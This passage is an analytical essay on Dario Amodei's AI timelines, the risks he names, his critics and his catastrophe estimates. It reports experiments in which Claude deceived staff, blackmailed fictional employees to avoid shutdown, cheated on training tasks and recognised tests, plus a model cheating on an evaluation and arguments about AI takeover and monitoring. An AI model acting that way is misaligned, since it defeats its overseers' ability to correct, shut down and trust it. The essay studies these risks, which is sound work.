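The estimates so far assume that the geniuses can do a job as well as a person. In their February 2026 interview, Patel questioned this with the example of his own video editors, who learn over several months what his audience likes and which compromises he prefers. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he cannot coach it to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. He doubted that AI would change the world much without the ability to learn on the job.

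Amodei answered that an AI editor could read Patel's earlier interviews, the public's reactions and the history of past edits, and then ask Patel questions. He said it would first need to become reliable at using a computer, and recalled that scores on one test of this had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in fifteen months. He also said that in programming, few people complain that a model has not spent a year at the company, because it can read the company's code before starting work.

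Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since if everything an employee needs to know is in the text, reading it can replace months of experience. Both have a point, and together they suggest that AI will more easily replace people whose knowledge is written down, which is a narrower claim than Amodei needs to predict a whole country of geniuses.

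He argues more broadly that models have two substitutes for learning on the job. Training gives them far wider knowledge than any person has, and they can also learn from what they read during a task. The text a model can consider at once, called its context, was then about a million tokens. He said that reading a million words would take him days or weeks. At 250 words a minute it takes about 67 hours, or eight working days, so six months of reading comes to roughly 15 million words, which longer contexts could hold. Patel had heard that models get worse at using very long contexts, and Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

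He thought the two substitutes "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve lasting on-the-job learning within a year or two. He was more confident that, even without such learning, AI could earn trillions of dollars and create the dangers he writes about. That seems right for some of the dangers, because attacking a computer network does not require learning a boss's preferences.

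As another reason for doubt, Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but completed about 20% less work. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous", and that the company could see it in the models it released every few months. The releases are better evidence than Amodei's certainty, because the programmers in the study had felt sure too. But the releases also reflect how much money and staff Anthropic has.

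### His forecasts and their record

In 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. In June, he thought it likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer".

| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
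|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In three years, a model will be hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation | Patel judged it correct in February 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026, possibly much later | No public evidence of a system that meets the whole definition |
| March 2025 | AI will write 90% of lines of code in three to six months | Roughly right for Anthropic by January 2026; unclear for programmers in general |
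| January 2026 | Powerful AI in as little as one to two years | Open until January 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years | Open until January 2031 |
| February 2026 | AI will do software engineering from end to end in one or two years | Open until February 2028 |
| February 2026 | Even odds of a country of geniuses in one to two years, or perhaps one to three | Open until February 2029 |
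| June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if scaling continues for a year or two | Open until June 2028 |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has moved from the start of 2026 to the middle of 2027, a shift of about 17 months in the 20 months between his first forecast and his latest. He always allowed for a later arrival, and he told Patel that being wrong by a year or two would not surprise him. But his answer has been "one to two years" for about two years, so it is more a sign of urgency than a date.

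The forecast about code, which Amodei made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, was roughly correct but means less than it seems to. He told Patel that it came true at Anthropic and for many users of its models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

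Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software" in a sense. Amodei agreed that counting lines is a weak test. He distinguished AI writing lines of code from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing and writing memos, and from a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He guessed that coding models sped up the total work by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By Amdahl's law, a company would get a 20% gain if AI made a sixth of its work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged. Anthropic seemed to have run into the limits on the returns to intelligence that Amodei described in 2024.

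The strongest result of late 2026 was in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that a function describing how prime numbers are distributed equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had developed with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and it is 17 million lines long.

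The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Community members had already vetted the formal statement of the problem. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, also quote Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who verified the proof on his own computer.

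A model that contributes this much to such a proof meets part of Amodei's standard for ability. But *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematics is also the kind of field in which Amodei's framework predicts the fastest gains, because proofs require no clinical trials and computers can check them, so the result provides little evidence about how soon AI will cure diseases.

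The evidence that models can work independently for long periods is less impressive. In January Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher, but unreliable because the model cheated. Powerful AI would have to complete tasks that take weeks, and do them better than the best people.

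Anthropic's spending is another test of his confidence. Patel asked why a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon did not buy as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was surer of the technology than of how quickly customers would pay for it, which might take one to five years. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but a company that bought computing power on that assumption would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. This is a good reason for caution, and it also means Anthropic has not staked its survival on his shortest timetable.

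### The country as a security problem

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumed that the geniuses would be well behaved and that people would use them well. In January 2026 he considered what would follow if neither were certain. He imagined a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, suddenly appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asked how the national security adviser of a major state should respond.

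The adviser would want to know what the country's people intended, who could hire them and who controlled them. Even if they were peaceful, they might put much of the world out of work or change society too fast for anyone to adapt. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably describe the country as the most serious threat to national security in a century, "possibly ever".

He does not explain the figure of 50 million. It falls within the range of 10 million to 100 million implied by his earlier numbers for a million copies, but that range already includes their speed, and here he adds a speed advantage again. The size of that advantage is unclear, because he writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, then that the country could take ten actions for each of ours, while the definition he repeats in the same essay gives 10 to 100 times. His argument would hold with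 any of these figures, which suggests that he chose them for illustration.

The limits Amodei described in 2024 would hold back a hostile country less evenly than a friendly one. Legal rules and the need for consent slow a company testing a drug, but an attacker can ignore them. A new weapon would still need materials, factories and tests. Breaking into a computer network or spreading propaganda depends much less on the physical world, so those dangers could arrive before most of the cures.

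Amodei admits that the comparison with a country is imperfect, because AI systems could have a much wider range of motives than people, from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". The AI is also easier to switch off than a country with its own territory and power stations, because it runs in a datacenter that someone else owns, provided the owner notices the danger and wants to stop it.

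The sudden appearance is the least realistic part of the image. A few weeks later Amodei told Patel that he expected a "soft takeoff", with steep but smooth progress, so governments would encounter weaker versions of the country first. By June he thought one of these weaker versions had arrived. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a risk AI poses to cybersecurity, proved that such systems now mattered to national strategy. But he doubted that a gradual arrival would give lawmakers enough warning, because Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from a toy to the full country of geniuses.

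## The dangers he names and his argument for each

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists five things that a national security adviser should fear from the country of geniuses. He writes that he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood" about any of them.

| Danger | What the adviser would ask | Main defences he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, which he calls "autonomy risks" | Is the country hostile? | Better training, interpretability, monitoring, disclosure |
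| Misuse for destruction | Could terrorists hire its people? | Refusals, filters, better protection against disease |
| Misuse for seizing power | Does a dictator or a company control it? | Keeping chips from China, limits on governments, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | What if it only competes for work? | Better data, philanthropy, taxes |
| Indirect effects | Can society cope with such fast change? | Help from AI that people can trust |

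His priorities have changed since he testified to the Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias, threats to privacy and misinformation were already present or about to be. Within two to three years, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. He put loss of control over autonomous systems last and gave it no date. He told the senators that this danger might sound like science fiction but was "at least potentially real", and that lawmakers might do best to practise on nearer risks. In 2026 he put loss of control first. By then researchers had seen models deceive and cheat in tests, and he relies heavily on those results.

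### AI that acts against its makers

Amodei believes the country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it tried. The lack of physical bodies would not stop the AI systems, because they could take control of self-driving cars and pay or persuade humans to act for them. So he focuses on whether AI systems would ever try, and he rejects two confident answers to that question.

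Amodei argues that training AI models to do what people ask does not guarantee that they will. He says models already do many things nobody asked for, including flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating, and he calls the training "more an art than a science". He is responding to the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that models trained this way would never turn on people. On that view, nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous because nothing in it could produce such an impulse, and the same is true of AI models.

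The other answer is that they almost inevitably would. Its supporters reason as follows:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them.
3. So the model learns a general tendency to seek power, or a way of reasoning that leads there.
4. It applies this lesson to the real world and takes control at people's expense.

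The idea that power is useful for almost any goal is usually called instrumental convergence. Amodei objects to treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof of how a trained model will behave, since such predictions have often failed, though he does not deny that the incentive exists. In his view, the argument assumes that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and works out the best means to reach it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that a model picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text it first learns to predict, and that later training mostly selects among them. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, not just what to achieve. A coding model might understand the argument that more power would help it finish a program, but still write the program without seeking power.

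His own argument needs less theory:

1. Training is imprecise, so models develop strange behaviours that nobody intended.
2. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to complete longer tasks.
3. Some of the persistent ones will be destructive, at first on a small scale.
4. The more capable the model, the more damage such behaviour can do, perhaps eventually to humanity as a whole.
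5. So misalignment is a real danger, though these premises do not make it inevitable or even probable.

He gives several examples of how it might happen. A model could imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. It could reason that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players. It could also develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent. His conclusion does not depend on any one of these stories, which makes it hard to refute. For the same reason, it does not show how large the risk is. The argument is equally valid whether coherent, destructive behaviour turns up in one model in a thousand or one in three, though the two situations are very different.

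Amodei thinks some such behaviour will appear only once a model is more powerful than people, because it can then do many things it could not do before, including hiding what it does. If he is right, developers will not be able to find and correct all of it while models are still weak.

### The experiments on Claude

Amodei supports the first three premises with Anthropic's tests of its own models:

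- Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic employees and undermined their instructions.
- Researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.
- Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it also began to behave destructively in other ways.

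He explains the last result by saying that Claude decided it must be a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by reversing the instruction. It now asks the model to cheat whenever it can and tells it that this helps researchers understand the training tasks, so cheating no longer conflicts with being good. The remedy's success fits his explanation, but his researchers were still testing the broader hypothesis behind it, that a model behaves like an author keeping a character consistent.

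Critics call such experiments entrapment, since the researchers build a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical response and then act surprised. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. He adds that the cheating experiment used real training tasks from Anthropic's production process. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks misalignment cannot happen, but it does not show how often it happens outside a laboratory, and the essay gives no rates for any of the three experiments. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to explain as entrapment, because the target was a real company.

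Other sceptics doubt that AI will become capable enough for any of this to matter. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues AI, and thinks innovation could continue without the doom if they changed their approach. That objection bears on Amodei's fourth premise, about scale. Even if the sceptics are right, models could still deceive and cheat, and do serious damage well short of catastrophe.

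Amodei also considers two reasons why misaligned models might do little harm. The first is that good AI systems could keep bad ones in check, much as people restrain each other. But developers use similar training methods and may build on only a few underlying models, so many systems could fail in the same way at once. Attack may also be easier than defence. The second reason is that companies test their models before release. But good results are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of these tests. In a separate experiment, researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated an evaluation as real, and its behaviour became worse.

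### The dispute over "doomerism"

People who expect a much higher risk than he does took offence at how Amodei described them. He warns against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk. He says that some of the least sensible voices, whom he does not name, became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their calls for extreme action without enough evidence made a backlash inevitable.

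In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls the word a slur. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and finds it odd that the head of a company called Anthropic accuses others of sounding religious. He also endorses a longer reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who objects to the labels and says Amodei's essay does not engage with the arguments for a high risk. Greenblatt thinks the mild phrase "autonomy risks" plays down what is at stake. Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, says that leaving opponents unnamed lets Amodei caricature them without having to defend the caricature.

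The complaint about the word is fair. A person can think an AI takeover is likely for reasons that have nothing to do with religion, and Amodei's definition makes it easy to dismiss that conclusion along with the tone.

On substance, the dispute turns on what an AI must be like to seek power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, says that the classic argument never required a single goal. Theorists talked about a machine that wanted only paperclips because it made the explanation simpler. He gives the example of a machine that wants several things:

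value = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks

A machine that maximises this total has as much use for the world's metal and energy as one that maximises only paperclips, even if the total includes a hundred more terms.

Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals does not matter. But Amodei also doubts that models choose actions by calculating what would best serve their goals, and the formula assumes they do. Mowshowitz replies that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also see the value of power, and that the psychological complexity of today's models is a way of coping with their limitations. He expects the complexity to disappear along with the limitations, leaving an AI that acts more or less optimally.

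That is a prediction about systems nobody has built, so tests on Claude cannot settle it. If Amodei is right about the pace of progress, those tests cannot support his view for long either, because he expects AI to build its own successors within a year or two. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz complain that he still discusses the danger as if progress would stop at the country of geniuses. If the geniuses quickly designed something far more capable than themselves, researchers might learn little about it from the personality of present models. Amodei's caution about theory is reasonable for the next generation of models, but he offers no comparable reason for confidence about later ones.

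### Why he wants to look inside the model

Amodei's first defence against misalignment is better training. Anthropic's latest constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains principles and the reasons for them instead of listing many rules. It describes the character of a good AI, in the hope that Claude will adopt this persona and act on it in situations nobody foresaw. Amodei thought Anthropic could train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of the document.

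A model that behaves well in every test may still have learned something else, such as behaving well when it detects a test. This is why he counts interpretability among the main defences. He devoted an essay to it in April 2025, "The Urgency of Interpretability", and returned to the argument in 2026. The research goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and look for patterns that match ideas people understand. They call these patterns features, and they have found tens of millions of them in Claude.
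2. They activate a feature artificially to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the feature plays a part in causing the behaviour.
3. They trace how features combine into circuits. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.
4. Before a release, they search the model for signs of deception, power-seeking or a tendency to behave differently during tests.

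Ordinary testing shows how a model behaved in the situations the testers thought of. In principle, someone who understood the model's internal mechanism could work out what it would do in other situations and tell whether its answers matched what it internally represented as true. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will soon break.

Interpretability also gives developers a second check that does not rely on the model's behaviour. Suppose behavioural tests and inspection of the network each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it only 1% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same faults are hard to find with both methods.

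Tens of millions of features may be most of what Claude represents or only a small part of it, and a search for deception can find only the forms that researchers know how to recognise. Mowshowitz considers the method useful but warns that it could stop working or lead people to think they know more than they do. For now, the method seems better at finding some problems than at proving that there are none.

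Amodei's other defences are to monitor models in use and to publish what goes wrong, so that other companies can look for the same faults. Anthropic's reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages. Careless companies could ignore all of this, so he also wants legislation, starting with transparency rules.

### Biological weapons and the 2023 forecast

People could misuse AI models even if the models did exactly what their users wanted. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which have rarely been found together. A person able to make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people lacks the skill and discipline. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but it failed to produce anthrax or Ebola, although one of its leading members had studied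 virology.

Amodei worries that AI could give a loner the skill of a virologist. He is less concerned about a model revealing a single fact than about one guiding a person of average ability through a process that takes weeks or months, fixing mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps someone repair a faulty computer.

By July 2023, Anthropic had spent six months studying this danger with biosecurity experts. They found that models could supply some of the steps missing from Google and textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei told the Senate that month that in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, there would be a substantial risk of models supplying all the missing steps unless developers added safeguards.

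He supported the forecast with a rough formula:

power of a model = number of chips × speed of each chip × effectiveness of the training methods

He said that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as effective each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or about 32 times over two years at the slower rate and 8,000 times over three years at the faster one. These figures don't measure how much virology a model would know, so his date was a judgement informed by the trend.

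By Amodei's later account, the forecast was close. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree but no special training in biology through the whole process. Anthropic is judging its own forecast here, and Amodei does not explain how it measured success.

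### What the trials of novices found

The best independent evidence comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

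| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

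This makes the upper end of Amodei's estimate look too high for laboratory work, since the range includes a doubling but not a tripling. He may have had other tasks in mind, and the results for work on a computer are much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

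The 2023 forecast was therefore more accurate about knowledge than about what novices can do with it in a laboratory. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found that the gap between describing a design and carrying it out mattered, but the study was too small to give a significant result. The models in Hong's trial are now more than a year old. A newer test, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The test involved no laboratory work, covered only one virus and did not produce a statistically significant result.

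Amodei's best argument against himself concerns motive. Few people want to cause a pandemic, the attacker might catch the disease, and months of careful work require patience that most violent people lack. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. But over several years and millions of people, he thinks there is a serious risk of at least one. The arithmetic of rare events explains why:

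chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If ten million people gain the ability and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of an attack that year is about 63%. If each person's chance is one in a billion, the chance of an attack is about 1%. The size of this danger therefore depends on how likely each person is to use the ability. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and no test of a model can measure it.

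Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He also supports screening orders for synthetic DNA, and points to an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Faster vaccines and cleaner air would help too, but he expects an epidemic to spread faster than any response.

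He says less about cyberattacks, although people have already used AI to carry them out on a large scale. Cyberattacks are less likely to kill, and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up.

### AI as a tool for seizing power

Amodei says we should probably worry substantially more about powerful governments and companies than about lone attackers. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse to carry out the worst orders. AI could do their work without refusing. He describes four tools: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that identifies dissenters from their conversations, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck".

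His evidence is mostly about early versions of these tools. China already uses AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority, and drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. He takes people's attachments to AI companions as a sign of how strongly more capable models could influence them. Extrapolating from these examples to an unbeatable army or mass brainwashing is speculation, but his argument about obedience doesn't depend on either, because a government that needs fewer people to enforce its orders is harder to resist even if its drones are ordinary.

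Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He admits it is awkward to rank companies like his own. He argues that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of customers. Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that the companies come fourth, and thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

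Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with superior AI from conquest. AI might help that country to locate submarines or disable warning systems, and a gradual takeover through propaganda might never give its target a clear moment to retaliate. Drones and cyberdefence could protect a country, but only if its own AI was about as good as the attacker's. A small lead might become permanent if each generation of AI helps to build the next.

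As a defence, he wants to deny China advanced chips and give democracies AI for their armies and intelligence services, but he also wants to stop those democracies from using it against their own citizens. He completely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He says American law may not be enough, because the government could probably legally record conversations in public places, and AI could then sort citizens by their loyalties. He would support a new civil liberties law or even a constitutional amendment. He thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons, so he asks only for great caution and oversight. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

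### Jobs and wealth

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Many economists replied that past technologies had destroyed jobs without causing lasting unemployment. He agrees with their history and explains it with the example of farming. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much:

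output per worker = 1 ÷ share of the work left for people

When machines do 99% of a job, the worker produces a hundred times as much. But this gain depends on people having something left to do. Once machines did almost all the work on farms, most farm workers had to find other jobs, first in factories and later in offices.

He gives four reasons why that may not work this time. AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. It can do many kinds of mental work at once, so a young person who cannot find a job in finance may not find one in law or consulting either. It tends to overtake less able workers first, and ability is harder to change than training. And developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave people something to do.

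Economists also reply that, because of comparative advantage, people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, since they could do the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei accepts the logic but doubts that it would protect wages if AI were thousands of times more productive. An AI a thousand times faster than a person could do an hour of human work in 3.6 seconds, so hiring the person is worthwhile only if explaining and checking the task takes less of the AI's time than that. He also doubts that physical work or jobs with a human touch could employ nearly everyone. Slow adoption by companies would delay the job losses, but his five-year estimate already allows for that.

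In January 2026 Amodei agreed with his critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He bases his forecast on how fast models are improving, especially at programming, and on his guess about how fast companies will adopt them, rather than on employment figures. Within one essay, he describes the forecast first as half of these jobs being displaced and later as half being "disrupted". A disrupted job may change a great deal without disappearing, so the weaker version could come true while most of the workers keep their jobs. By repeating "one to five years" in 2026, he also moved the deadline from 2030 to the beginning of 2031.

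His other economic worry is concentrated wealth. He values the world's labour at about $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price would earn $3 trillion a year. Its owners' fortunes could far exceed John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of American output in his day. Amodei fears for democracy in such a world, since governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs them. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people will lose this influence however the money is shared, and that AI systems themselves may end up controlling much of the money.

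Amodei wants better data on which jobs AI is changing, and Anthropic publishes figures on how customers use its models. He would encourage companies to do more with their existing staff rather than cut jobs. He also calls for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and says Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. He describes these measures as ways to gain time, which seems right, since none of them would restore people's economic importance.

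### Side effects of rapid change

The last danger is a group of problems that could arise even if AI is obedient, terrorists fail and the economy adjusts. A century of medical progress in a few years might let people alter their intelligence, and Amodei worries that some would become unstable or hungry for power. People might become addicted to AI companions, or follow an AI's instructions all day and lead a pleasant life without freedom. Many could lose their sense of purpose if machines did everything better.

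He presents these scenarios only as illustrations and offers little evidence for them beyond early reports of delusions, suicides and romantic attachments involving chatbots. Mowshowitz says the idea that medical progress could make people power-hungry sounds more like science fiction than anything prominent "doomers" have said. Amodei is more hopeful about human purpose, because people already enjoy doing things they are not the best in the world at.

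His main defence is to have AI help people foresee and prevent such problems. This can work only if the model acts in its users' long-term interests and no government has turned it into a tool for controlling people, so developers and governments must first deal with the earlier dangers.

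## His estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Between 2023 and 2025, Amodei gave several interviewers estimates, ranging from 10% to 25%, of the chance that AI would go badly wrong. He was describing a wider range of disasters than human extinction, though people often quote his estimates as the chance that AI will kill everyone. When an interviewer asked him for a percentage in September 2026, he declined to give one.

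### The figures and the questions behind them

| Date | Question | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Is he ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "Maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong" |
| Probably October 2023 | How probable is an AI catastrophe? | 10% to 25% |
| 17 September 2025 | What is his p(doom)? | 25% that things go "really, really badly", 75% that they go "really, really well" |
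| 17 June 2026 | Could something Anthropic built cause the collapse of civilisation? | No new figure |
| 12 September 2026 | Could AI kill all humans, and how likely is that? | No figure; "some chance that things will go wrong", but "not all that high" |

Amodei gave the first figure at a conference in Utah. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports that Amodei had just sorted AI's risks into short, medium and long term. He put existential risk at "the extreme end" of the long-term group and advised the audience not to "freak out about" it. The journalist Jeremy Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI in general, so the "this" in Amodei's phrase "this will go wrong" probably meant AI as a whole.

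The range of 10% to 25% is harder to trace. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives it, without a date, as his estimate of the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". It probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, a podcast episode from 6 October 2023 with a segment called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". When Amodei said 25% in 2025, Axios noted that he had given that number before. He may therefore have been repeating an old estimate, so his answer is weak evidence that he had become more worried.

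Amodei does not appear to have given a new estimate in 2026. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), interviewer Emily Chang told him that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25%. He did not dispute the number or the description, though this is weaker evidence of his view than an estimate he gave himself would be. Earlier in the interview, he said he was "increasingly optimistic" that the world would get through the dangerous period.

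### How several dangers can add up to 25%

Many people might survive the collapse of civilisation. Mass unemployment and a permanent dictatorship, two of the dangers Amodei describes in his essays, could also ruin the future without killing everyone. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes "badly" to include existential risks, serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems society depends on. That is the journalist's interpretation, but it fits the rest of what Amodei has written.

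An example with invented numbers shows how a broad figure can contain much smaller ones. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 10%, the chance of catastrophic misuse by terrorists or governments is 10%, and the chance of an economic disaster is 8%. If the three are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.92) = 25.5%

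The three risks are probably not independent. For instance, a careless race between companies would make all three more likely. An example with 100 possible futures, again using invented numbers, shows the effect of overlap. People lose control of AI in 15 of them, catastrophic misuse happens in 12 and economic disaster in 10, which adds up to 37. But six of these futures contain two of the disasters and three contain all three, so the sum overcounts by 12, and at least one disaster happens in 25 of the 100 futures.

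Both examples end at about 25%, although the chance of losing control is 10% in the first and 15% in the second. If half of the cases of lost control killed everyone and the other disasters killed far fewer people, the chance of extinction would be 5% in the first example and 7.5% in the second. Amodei has not published a breakdown like this, so nobody can work out his estimate of the chance of extinction from his 25% figure.

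His 2025 answer was also rougher than it sounds. The 25% and the 75% total 100%, which leaves no probability for a mixed outcome, such as a world where AI cures most cancers but many people never find work again. He was probably dividing the future into mostly good and mostly bad rather than adding up the chances of particular events.

### What is missing from the number

A p(doom) expresses how strongly a person believes that a catastrophe will happen. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rains on about a quarter of the days when she gives a 25% chance of rain, but nobody can check a p(doom) that way, because there is only one future. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has given an estimate himself, told CNN that anyone who gives one "is really just making a wild guess". Listeners can still infer that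 a person who says 25% is more worried than one who says 1%.

Amodei gave no time limit for his estimates in 2023 or 2025. If the risk is 10% in each decade, it comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years, so a person who says 10% and a person who says 27% may hold the same view. The risk is unlikely to be constant, however. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and most people who worry about this expect the danger to rise sharply once AI becomes much more capable.

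Speakers also mean different things by "doom". Some mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or people losing control over society. Two people who agree on how likely each possible future is could still give different numbers because they count different futures as doom.

The least obvious gap concerns how people will respond to the danger. A speaker may be estimating what happens if nobody does anything more about safety, or may already have allowed for the safeguards that governments and companies will probably adopt. The total depends on both possibilities:

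total risk = (chance of a good response × risk after a good response) + (chance of a bad response × risk after a bad response)

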